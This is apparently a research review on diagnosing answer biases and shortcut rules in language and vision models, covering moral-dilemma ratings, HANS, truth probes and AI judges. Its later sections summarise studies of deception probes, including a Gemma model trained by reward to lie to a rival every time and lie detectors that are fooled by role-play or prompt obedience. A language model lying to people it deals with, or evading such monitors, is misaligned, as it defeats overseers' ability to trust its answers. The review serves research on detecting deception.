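The cheapest remedy is to ask both questions and use the symmetrised score, z, so that a constant answer no longer passes for an opinion. But a strong bias also leaves little room for a stance to appear. Since p₊ and p₋ both lie between 0 and 1,

|z| + |b| ≤ 1

For Sonnet 4.5, b averages −0.91 when "yes" comes first, so the size of z can average at most 0.09. The model did have opinions, since its ratings put its stance at −0.95 on one dilemma and +0.67 on another. Symmetrising removes the bias from the score but can't restore information missing from the model's answers.

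Ratings avoid the words "yes" and "no". Huang had the models rate how acceptable the action was, and separately how acceptable its alternative was, on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The stance is the action's rating minus the alternative's, as a share of the scale. If the action gets 3 out of 10 and the alternative gets 7, the stance is −0.4. If a model rates everything high, the subtraction cancels that tendency. The prompts also varied the wording and whether a high number meant acceptable or unacceptable.

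Across these forms, the 23 configurations' stances typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to +1, which is small beside the bias of −0.91 but not negligible. Ratings also worked badly for two smaller open models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's stances varied by 0.40 without reasoning and 0.18 with it. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B's stances varied by only 0.20 without reasoning because it rated nearly every dilemma close to the middle of the scale. Testers therefore need to check the spread between items as well as the agreement between forms.

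The third remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model classify the reply. Huang collected 23,035 such replies from 21 configurations and gave them to judge models from two families. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and they agreed on its direction in all 22,471 of these cases. Their few disagreements were about whether a reply contained a decision.

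The judges also have to choose between labels, so their own biases could have affected the results. Huang swapped the order of the judges' options in 2,257 cases and changed their labels in 1,123, and no decision changed direction. In a blind check of 120 deliberately difficult replies, Huang disagreed with a judge about direction once. Huang and the judges agreed less often on whether the model had decided at all, at 88% with one judge and 78% with the other. A tester should therefore keep "no clear decision" as a separate outcome.

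The stances from free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and the symmetrised answers. Free text is probably the best of the three for a model like Sonnet 4.5, though it requires a second model call for each reply. It doesn't remove every bias, because a model biased towards inaction can show that bias in its own words just as well as with "no".

### Consistency and accuracy

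Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so these methods measure a model's consistency rather than its accuracy. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial action at +0.99, while the average for the other frontier models was −0.67. Its free-text answers agreed with its ratings, so it was consistent even though it disagreed with the other models. Huang's test cannot show which view is right.

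Where there is an answer key, the same formulas can be applied class by class. In the test of "big" and "small", the two sentences about an object act as the reversed questions. Let p₊ be the share of "big" sentences that the model calls true, and p₋ the share of "small" sentences that it calls false. A positive z then means that the model tends to judge objects big. The stacked-attention model judged about 26% of the big objects and 28% of the small ones to be big, which gives:

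| | z for big objects | z for small objects | b over all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always answers "true" | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Treats every object as small | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Stacked attention | −0.48 | −0.44 | about 0 |

Changing the answer words would therefore not correct the stacked-attention model, because its leaning is in the stance.

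## Checking the error pattern against rules the model may have learned instead

A breakdown of accuracy shows where a model makes errors, but different rules can produce errors in the same places. To find out which rule a model might be following, a tester lists candidate rules, works out how often each would be right in every cell of the breakdown, and compares those accuracies with the model's. This takes no further training. If a program drew the test items, a few lines of code can apply each rule to all of them.

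### Profiles of five rules

The table gives five profiles for SET+POS, the MALeViC task in which an object is judged big or small only against objects of its own shape. Pezzelle and Fernández report the totals of 97%, 65% and 92%. The other figures follow from those totals and the rules.

| Rule | "Big, true" | "Small, false" | "Small, true" | "Big, false" | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule (k = 0.29) | 94–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% | 97% |
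| Always small | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Threshold over the whole scene | 30–65% | 30–65% | 65–100% | 65–100% | 65% |
| Biggest of its shape is big, all others small | 84% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Ignore the adjective (read it as "big") | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The biggest object of a shape always counts as big, so the biggest-only rule never misclassifies a small object. All its mistakes are on big objects, and an overall accuracy of 92% means it gets 84% of big objects right.

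The whole-scene rule also makes most of its mistakes on big objects. With k = 0.29, the threshold is 0.71 × Max + 0.29 × Min. Adding the other shapes can only raise Max and lower Min, and Max has more than twice the weight, so the threshold usually rises. The ranges in the table are the widest that a total of 65% allows.

FiLM's best run on SET+POS reached 92%, the same score as the biggest-only rule, so total accuracy could not show whether FiLM had learned to apply a threshold. Pezzelle and Fernández therefore needed the hard set, where the biggest-only rule scores 50%. FiLM's best run scored 73% there, so it must have been doing more than applying that rule.

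FiLM might still have used the biggest-only rule on some items and the intended rule on others. If the intended rule scores about 92% on this hard set, as it does on POS-hard, a model that used it on 55% of items and the biggest-only rule on the rest would get 73% overall. It would get at most about half of the big objects right and nearly all of the small ones, which is roughly as lopsided as the stacked-attention model's results. FiLM's results were more even, which is evidence against this mixture even though it fits the overall accuracy.

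The stacked-attention model called most objects in the hard set small, but "always small" does not describe it, because that rule would score 50% on the ordinary test, where the model averaged 77.5%. The model may instead have learned a rough version of the biggest-only rule. This guess fits both results better, because a model that mainly looks for the biggest object of each shape will call most of the others small.

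The exact wording of a rule affects which errors it predicts. A model that takes "big" to mean "biggest" and "small" to mean "smallest" would reject every sentence in the hard set, and so get all the false ones right and all the true ones wrong. The stacked-attention model did well on "small, true" sentences, which excludes this version of the rule.

### Pairs of adjective and noun that the model has not seen

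A model that ignored the adjective would score 50% on SET+POS, so FiLM must have used the word there. Pezzelle and Fernández also tested whether models learn "big" as a word that can combine with any noun. They trained new models on 8,000 items from the half of the dataset in which "big" describes only circles and rectangles, and "small" only squares and triangles. They then tested the models on 1,000 other items with the same adjective-noun pairs and 1,000 with the opposite pairs, such as "big square" and "small circle".

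| Model | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 60.8% | 40.4% |
| Stacked attention | 78.1% | 23.5% |
| FiLM | 84.9% | 15.3% |

FiLM would have scored about 85% on both tests if it had learned what the adjectives mean, and would have dropped to about 50% if its answers on the new pairs had been random. Its score of 15% fits neither case, so it needs another explanation.

In this training data, the shape predicts the adjective, so a model can answer "true" whenever a circle is big for its picture, without using the word "big". When the sentence calls the circle small, the model gives the same answer, but the correct answer has reversed, which turns 85% accuracy into 15%. FiLM therefore still judged size correctly about 85% of the time. The other two models show the same reversal, but they judged size less accurately.

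Pooling the results would have hidden this pattern, because FiLM scored 50% overall on a test with equal numbers of seen and unseen pairs. Splitting that test by sentence type would not have helped much either, because "big, true" combines circles and rectangles, where FiLM did well, with squares and triangles, where it did badly. To see the pattern, the tester has to split the results by adjective and shape together.

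Deleting the adjective is a more direct test. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Big Generalizations with Small Data*, gave FiLM sentences such as "The white rectangle is a rectangle". Its accuracy stayed at 85% on the seen pairs and 15% on the unseen ones. When they did the same with a FiLM model trained on all the pairs equally often, its accuracy fell to 49% and 53%, so deletion does harm a model that relies on the word. The original model's encodings of the sentences formed four clusters, one for each shape, with "big" and "small" mixed together in all of them.

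The failure reflects the training data more than FiLM's design, since nothing in those 8,000 items rewarded attention to the adjective. Pezzelle and Fernández contrast the models with four-year-olds, who can apply "tall" to objects with made-up names. The comparison is a little unfair because the children had presumably heard "tall" used of many things, whereas the models had seen each adjective with only two nouns.

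### Inference from shared words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used the same method on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected the models of using three shortcut rules. The broadest is that a sentence implies any other sentence made only of its words. Of the other two, one covers only unbroken stretches of the sentence and the other only complete phrases or clauses within it. In MNLI, the dataset they used for training, 2,158 examples supported the broadest rule and only 261 contradicted it.

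Their test set, HANS, has 10,000 items for each rule, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The table shows the accuracy of the language model BERT in 2019 and in a replication, *UNMASK* (2026), which also tests several methods of correcting the model.

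| | Shared words | Unbroken stretch | Complete phrase or clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence follows, 2019 | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Does not follow, 2019 | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| Does not follow, 2026 | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Does not follow, best correction, 2026 | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

A model that always answered "it follows" would have nearly the same profile on HANS as the 2019 BERT, because every HANS item satisfies at least one of the shortcut rules. But BERT got 84% right on the ordinary MNLI test, which has three possible answers, and this rules out the explanation that it always gives the same one.

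Difficulty does not explain the error pattern well either. McCoy and colleagues gave some of the items to 95 crowd workers, who found them hard, averaging 76%, but did not lean towards one answer. They were right on 75% of the items where the second sentence follows from the first and 77% of those where it does not.

Splitting the results into smaller groups shows that no single rule describes BERT completely. Its accuracy on the shared-word items is 16% overall, but it is 39% on items such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% on items that swap subject and object.

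In *UNMASK*, overall accuracy on HANS was 52% with standard training and 65% with the best correction. These scores are for BERT, which is far smaller than current language models, so they are a poor guide to how current models would do. Researchers still use HANS on somewhat larger models. For example, *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used it to look for the same weakness in Llama-2-7B.

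Testers can also score one set of answers against two rules, as *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) did with syllogisms. On average, the models' answers agreed with logical validity 81.7% of the time and with the believability of the conclusion 56.2% of the time. A model that considered only logic would match believability as often as the two rules agree with each other. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, was right about validity 99.5% of the time and matched believability 51.6% of the time, so good logic produces a believability score in the fifties on this test. The average therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that models struggle to judge plausibility. Llama 3.2 3B is more likely to be using a plausibility rule, because its answers matched believability more often than validity, by 14.5 points.

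### Truth probes and negation

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a statement, and predicts whether the statement is true. Its designers hope it detects what the model represents as true, but it could instead detect something that only correlates with truth in its training data.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, which had been left out of training, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60% after training that included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

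Two simple rules help to interpret the 37% to 41%. A probe that ignored "not" would show the same mirror image as FiLM and score about 18%. A probe for "true and not negated" would reject every negated statement and score about 50%, since roughly half of them are true. The result lies between these scores, so it fits neither rule. Separate accuracies for true and false negated statements would help distinguish the rules, because a probe following the second rule would get every false one right and every true one wrong.

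Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation, and rewards it for giving one a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. The probes met that goal, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the model's last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one. The probe in another layer gave a similar result. Both had learned to detect the word "not", so they gave nearly every negated statement the same verdict. In a third layer, the probe had found some other feature unrelated to truth.

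They explain that many properties besides truth satisfy the consistency requirement. For any property P of a statement x, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, is always 1. So a probe could be perfectly consistent while detecting whether a statement is both true and commonly believed.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the failure on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on plain statements from six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On one topic, results were perfect with the trained Llama-3.1-8B but near chance with a randomly initialised copy, so the probes were not creating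 the distinction themselves.

However, Bao and colleagues count any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard. The AUC also does not depend on the classification threshold, so a probe could rank negated statements correctly and still classify nearly all of them as false. Bao and colleagues would count that as a success, while Levinstein and Herrmann would count it as a failure. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, although the trend across models is good evidence that results from one model do not carry over to another.

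### Labels that agree throughout training

FiLM could ignore the adjective because the shape always predicted it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) describes the same problem in probes meant to catch deception, and calls it perfect aliasing. The paper uses a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either.

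With a rival, the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe's AUCs for the two must add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on the ally conversations then had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth. The information was still there, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The low AUC therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide what it knew. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison does not measure how much separating the two labels helped.

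Two probes can also have the same validation accuracy but follow opposite rules. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were each 100% accurate on new ally conversations, but their AUCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986.

After the same kind of training, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B seemed to lie to the rival about half the time (46.5% and 53.5%). Jayabahu split their answers by the true value and found that each model always gave the rival the same answer, which was false whenever the secret value was the other one.

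The prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe on Gemma-2-9B was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which suggests it was not simply detecting a word from the prompt. But that version does not fully test the original result, because none of the models lied reliably in it.

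### Lie detectors under role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared probes with three rival rules. They collected 8,916 answers from three language models, which sometimes answered as ordinary assistants and sometimes played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, every true answer came with the assistant's prompt and every false one with a character's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In a second version, both answers followed the character's prompt.

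They then built three tests in which a possible shortcut favors the false answer. In the first, the false answer is the more likely text. In the second, it matches what a character privately believes. In the third, only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. For example, the request is to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, and the response is either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives AUCs for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

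| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

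The new probe's training data includes questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer, so the probe could not learn to detect obedience to the prompt instead of truth. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 under role-play is better evidence that it detects truth, because the training data contained no role-played characters.

On the obedience test, all but one of the older probes ranked the answers in the wrong order, and the exception had an AUC of 0.000 on the test of a character's belief. But a probe can fail the obedience test and still work under role-play. The probe that learned from paired answers scored 0.032 on obedience and 0.901 with the shared character prompt, even though the true answers there also disobey the prompt. The model may represent obeying a formatting instruction differently from staying in character.

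A probe can also pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but had an AUC of only 0.171 with the shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues think this points to other confounding factors they have not identified.

An error pattern can exclude a rule, but it can't prove that a model or probe has the intended concept, because a rule that nobody has listed may produce the same pattern. More tests can exclude more rules, but not all of them. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that some alternatives to truth are especially hard to exclude. To separate "true" from "true and commonly believed", a tester needs true statements that few people believe, and the labels of those statements are the most open to dispute.

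### Failures that do not show a missing concept

A bad profile can also mislead, because a model may have the right information but use it wrongly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone who gets lost in Toronto every time because they hold an accurate map the wrong way round. FiLM's 15% on unseen pairs was a similar failure, since it judged size correctly but applied those judgements to the wrong question. BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects may have been another. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT probably had the information about which noun was the subject, because it did well on tests of subject-verb agreement, and that training on MNLI had not taught it to use that information for inference.

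Yetman also argues that carrying information is not enough for representation. A map carries information about the ink its printer had, but it does not represent the ink to a traveller whose behaviour never depends on it. By this standard, a successful probe is incomplete evidence of representation, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. When Jayabahu pushed the lying Gemma-2-9B's activations along the direction the successful probe had found, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Stronger pushes, or pushes in other layers, might have had more effect.

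Some errors come from the demands of the task, such as judging objects close to the threshold. A tester can allow for them by adding one more profile to the list, for a model that applies the intended rule but measures imprecisely. FiLM's uneven results on the hard set are compatible with this profile, but the stacked-attention model's 26% accuracy on big objects is not. A model that overestimated sizes as often as it underestimated them would get at least half of the big objects right.

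## Finding the cause of the bias and checking a correction

A table of accuracies shows that a model favours one answer, but not why. The cause may lie in the training examples, the way the model processes its input, or later training. To find it, researchers change one suspected factor, keep the rest the same, and compare the table's cells before and after. The comparison also shows whether the change corrects the bias. If it does, accuracy should rise in the weak cells and stay roughly the same in the strong ones.

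### Gaps in the training examples

FiLM, the best of the models trained on MALeViC, got 85% of familiar adjective-noun pairs right and 15% of unseen ones, because it ignored the adjective. If gaps in the training data caused this, filling them should help. In their second study of 2019, Pezzelle and Fernández changed some of the sentences in the same 8,000 training items, in which "big" had described only circles and rectangles. For example, a true sentence that called a rectangle big became a false sentence that called it small. The pictures and the number of items stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the new combinations. They made seven versions of the data and trained FiLM three times on each.

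| Changed items | 0% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 25.6% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs correct | 85% | 84% | 83% | 74% | 75% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Originally unseen pairs correct | 15% | 27% | 44% | 45% | 65% | 74% | 72% | 75% |
| Sum | 100 | 111 | 127 | 119 | 140 | 155 | 146 | 150 |

Changing 0.8% of the data, or 64 items, raised accuracy on the originally unseen pairs from 15% to 27%. Changing 6.4% raised it to 65%, and changing half raised it to 75%. With 6.4% of the items changed, a model that still ignored the adjective could have fitted up to 93.6% of the training items, but FiLM learned a more general rule.

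The last row is a quick check for a model that ignores the adjective. Such a model's two accuracies add up to about 100, compared with 200 for a perfect model. Pezzelle and Fernández also checked this directly by swapping the adjective in the test sentences. FiLM's answer almost never changed when it had trained on the original data, but it changed more often as the share of new combinations grew.

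On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, accuracy rose from an uninformative 50% to 77% in the last version, but this average hides a 10-point fall in accuracy on familiar pairs. FiLM probably had not become worse at judging size. Previously it could work out the answer from the object's shape and size, but now it also had to take account of the adjective. Training on twice as much data, half of it for each kind of pair, removed the loss, and FiLM got 91% of the familiar pairs and 90% of the others right.

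The correction did not carry over to shapes that lacked the new examples. In another experiment, FiLM was trained on both adjectives with triangles and circles, but only on small squares and big rectangles. It then correctly judged 22% of the sentences about big squares and 23% of those about small rectangles. Deleting the adjective reduced its accuracy to chance on triangles and circles but made no difference on squares and rectangles, so it had learned to use the adjective only for triangles and circles. When a bias is corrected by adding examples, it is therefore useful to leave out some of the combinations the model gets wrong and check whether they improve too.

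### Attention inside the model

Even when a bias comes from the training data, researchers can look for the part of the model that produces it. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested the image model LLaVA-1.5 7B on six benchmarks made of flip pairs, each with one "yes" item and one "no" item. The model answered "yes" 95% of the time on Winoground and 92% on SugarCrepe, where half of the correct answers are "yes". On HallusionBench, where 42% of the correct answers are "yes", it answered "yes" 90% of the time.

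Their suspect was attention, the set of weights that determines how much the model uses each part of its input. The input consists of the image, the user's question and a system part, which contains a start marker and general instructions. In models of this kind the system part often receives over 70% of the attention, much of it on tokens that carry little meaning. In the last 8 of the model's 32 layers, Chan and colleagues set the system part's attention to zero and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had:

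new share = old share + system share × old share / (image share + question share)

If the system part had 70% of the attention, the image 20% and the question 10%, the image would now get 20 + 70 × 20/30, or about 67%, and the question about 33%.

The table shows the results for the four benchmarks where exactly half of the correct answers are "yes". Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. The last two rows can be calculated from the overall accuracy and the yes-rate.

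| | Winoground | SugarCrepe | NaturalBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate | 95.4% → 75.4% | 92.0% → 85.7% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 42.3% → 29.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 53.4% → 57.9% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% |
| Paired accuracy | 7.4% → 19.5% | 15.2% → 25.9% | 21.6% → 34.6% | 30.8% → 21.5% |
| "Yes" items correct | 98.8% → 83.3% | 99.6% → 98.5% | 95.9% → 82.7% | 71.3% → 51.8% |
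| "No" items correct | 8.0% → 32.5% | 15.5% → 27.0% | 24.6% → 49.4% | 86.7% → 93.9% |

Paired accuracy more than doubled on Winoground but fell by 9 points on MME. Chan and colleagues suggest that MME differs because many of its questions are about the whole picture, such as what kind of place it shows. A rough impression is often enough to answer these, whereas the other benchmarks depend on small details. They think attention to the system part makes the model more likely to use such impressions.

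The cells point to a simpler explanation. The change made "no" more frequent on every benchmark, which helps only where the model says "yes" too often. On MME the model already said "no" too often, so the change made that bias worse. The results on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, also fit this explanation. Accuracy rose from 82% to 85% on the part where the model had answered "yes" 58% of the time, and fell slightly on the two parts where it had done so 50% and 52% of the time.

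Discriminability, estimated roughly from the accuracies on "yes" and "no" items, fell from 0.84 to 0.51 on Winoground, from 1.60 to 1.55 on SugarCrepe, from 1.05 to 0.93 on NaturalBench and from 1.67 to 1.59 on MME. These values are less reliable than AUCs, but they are no evidence that the model became better at telling the two kinds of item apart. A simple change of threshold might have had a similar effect.

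Paired accuracy can't settle this, because it also rises when a model just says "no" more often. A program that ignored the questions and said "yes" at random 75.4% of the time would get 18.5% of the pairs right, almost as many as the corrected model got on Winoground. On SugarCrepe, a similar program would have scored 12%, and the corrected model did much better than that.

Other experiments support the claim that this attention affects the answer "yes". Removing it without giving it to the image and question had little effect. Doing both also had little effect when the model had to choose between "A" and "B" in NaturalBench, where overall accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. In one example, the model was asked whether a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries showed a normal scene. Its answer went from "yes" to "no", but its explanation described the topping as unusual both times. This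 fits a bias in the answer word better than a failure to see what is in the picture.

The evidence for a general cause is weaker. The same change did not consistently improve the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B, and it made "yes" answers more frequent on three of five benchmarks. In Qwen2-VL-7B, from another model family, it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### What later training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further on example dialogues and on preferences between answers. This post-training can create a bias or remove one. Comparing the base model with the post-trained model on the same prompts shows which happened. Comparing probes with answers helps to show whether the model has information it doesn't use.

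Laubrock made both comparisons for six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and a probe separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly in all six models. The table gives the discriminability of the models' own answers, calculated from the AUC. The highest possible value with this number of statements is 4.54.

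| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training greatly improved the answers of four models. The two Gemma base models gave little probability to either "True" or "False", so their starting values are less reliable. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus almost always answered "False", which suggests a preference for that answer. The negative value for Apertus means that its ranking was also inverted, which a new threshold would not have fixed.

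The base models may have judged whether the city and country belong together and ignored the word "not". A probe trained on plain statements made this mistake in both models, with a discriminability on negated statements of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After the first stage of post-training, which uses example dialogues, both values were positive. Laubrock did not check whether the models' answers followed the probe item by item.

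To find where training had made the improvement, Laubrock copied internal states from the version trained on dialogues into the base model, at one layer and at selected positions in the prompt. Copying the states that come after the statement, halfway through the network, raised discriminability from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus and from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2, as high as the trained versions scored on the same statements. In OLMo 2, the states of the statement itself also accounted for 82% of the improvement at an earlier layer, so training had changed how this model encodes a negated statement as well as how it answers.

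A full repair also requires high accuracy on both true and false statements, which high discriminability does not guarantee.

The same models showed the opposite pattern when judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median discriminability of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers were often near or below chance, and post-training lowered their discriminability in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Probes trained on a base model's encoding of the texts worked nearly as well on the post-trained version, so the post-trained models still had the information but used it less well.

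The difference may come from the training data. Laubrock searched the dialogues used to train OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. The search could have missed requests with unusual wording, and the correlation doesn't show that the requests to judge truth caused the repair.

### Two thousand added labels

Laubrock therefore tested the effect of labels directly. Every training run started from the OLMo 2 base model and used the same 20,000 dialogues. Some runs added about 2,000 judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a German news article, with either correct or random labels. Other runs added the same articles but asked about their topic instead, to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of practice at answering questions about a text. The table shows the discriminability of the answers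 on new texts, averaged over three runs.

| Added judgements | Similar news articles | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels made the answers nearly perfect on similar articles and much better on newspaper and textbook texts from other sources. On chat messages, the same training made the answers fall below chance. The average over the three collections on the right rose from about −0.05 to 1.00, so the average alone would have made the training look successful.

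The model had apparently learned features that distinguish AI news from human news, and in chats those features indicate the wrong class. A probe trained on news in the base model had a discriminability of −0.44 on the chat messages. After training with correct labels, the model's scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the probe's, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Simple classifiers that used only words or strings of letters from the news articles also reversed the two classes in chats, so the reversal is a property of the texts.

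This experiment shows that a few labels can determine the direction of a model's judgements. It does not explain why the official post-training of OLMo 2 made its judgements worse. The runs without added judgements used about 2% of the official dialogues and did not reproduce that decline.

A similar comparison can rule out a suspected cause. Chodavarapu found that further training on image questions raised the yes-rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the hardest part of POPE from 43% to 62%. Most of the increase did not come from the two terms that the training method added to the usual objective, because training on the answers alone, without either term, still gave a yes-rate of 59%. It must have come from the examples or some other part of the training.

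Chodavarapu's starting yes-rate of 43% is well below the 58% that Chan and colleagues measured for a model of the same name on the same part of POPE. The prompts or the selection of questions may have differed. The yes-rate before a correction should therefore be measured in the same test as the yes-rate after it, not taken from another paper.

### Overcorrection

A correction can remove one leaning and introduce the opposite one. *CAST* (2026) presents a method that uses captions to steer a model's attention to the image, and reports that it substantially reduces the bias towards "yes" in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The published counts for one part of POPE make it possible to work out the rest:

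| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" items correct | 1,360 of 1,500 (90.7%) | 1,277 of 1,500 (85.1%) |
| "No" items correct | 1,226 of 1,500 (81.7%) | 1,380 of 1,500 (92.0%) |
| Overall accuracy | 86.2% | 88.6% |
| Yes-rate | 54.5% | 46.6% |
| d′ | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| c | −0.21 | +0.18 |

Accuracy rose by about 10 points in the weak cell and fell by between 5 and 6 in the strong one. Discriminability also rose, so the method did more than move the threshold. But the model is now biased towards "no" almost as much as it was towards "yes". On another part of POPE, where the model already had hardly any bias (89.3% and 86.9%), the method introduced one (86.0% and 94.5%). A slightly higher threshold for "no" might keep the better discriminability without the new bias.

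Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, tried to reduce the same bias through training. They attribute it to the original training data, where most instructions call for an affirmative answer. Their dataset has 30,000 pairs, each with a correct response and a version that a language model edited to make it wrong. The two responses are similar in length and style, so a model can't learn to prefer the correct one by those features. The correct answers to the yes-or-no questions are split evenly between "yes" and "no".

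Models trained to prefer the correct responses said "yes" less often on NaturalBench, to the point that they said "no" more often than "yes". The shift was strongest in LLaVA-1.5 13B. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception and reasoning, and that model's rise in benchmark score from 14.9 to 18.2 gives this some support. Balanced examples alone did not produce the gain, since the same model's score fell to 13.7 when it learned to imitate the correct responses.

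Half of the yes-or-no questions in NaturalBench have "yes" as the correct answer, so a model that favours "no" is also biased. Better perception should raise accuracy on the "no" items without lowering it on the "yes" items. If accuracy on the "yes" items fell, part of the change was only a shift towards answering "no". The overall score can rise in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

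An improvement in accuracy on only one class can be misleading. The model that called most objects small got 26% of the big objects and 72% of the small ones right, for an overall accuracy of 49%. A correction that raised accuracy on big objects to 72% without changing accuracy on small ones would be a real repair, and overall accuracy would rise to 72%. But a program that ignored the picture and answered "big" at random 72% of the time would also get 72% of the big objects right. It would get only 28% of the small ones right, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

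## Reading AI judges, refusals and lie detectors by class

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers and report the share it accepts as the second model's accuracy. If the judge is biased towards accepting answers, the reported accuracy will be too high for most systems. Similar problems arise when researchers use a judge's verdicts to measure how well a model refuses dangerous requests or how common lies are in a set of messages.

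### Judges that accept almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on feedback for programming students. Fourteen language models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments, and the same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and labelling five of these six sets took about 200 hours.

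Most of the judges accepted at least 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so failing to reject them barely lowered overall accuracy. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 90.7% of the time, slightly less often than a program that accepted every comment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments and accepted the fewest valid ones. In the table, the first three rows for Gemini follow from its published rates and the 7.5% share of invalid comments. The signal detection measures treat a valid comment as the signal.

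| | Judge with rates of 96% and 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Valid comments accepted | 96% | 83.8% |
| Invalid comments rejected | 25% | 53.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.7% | 81.5% |
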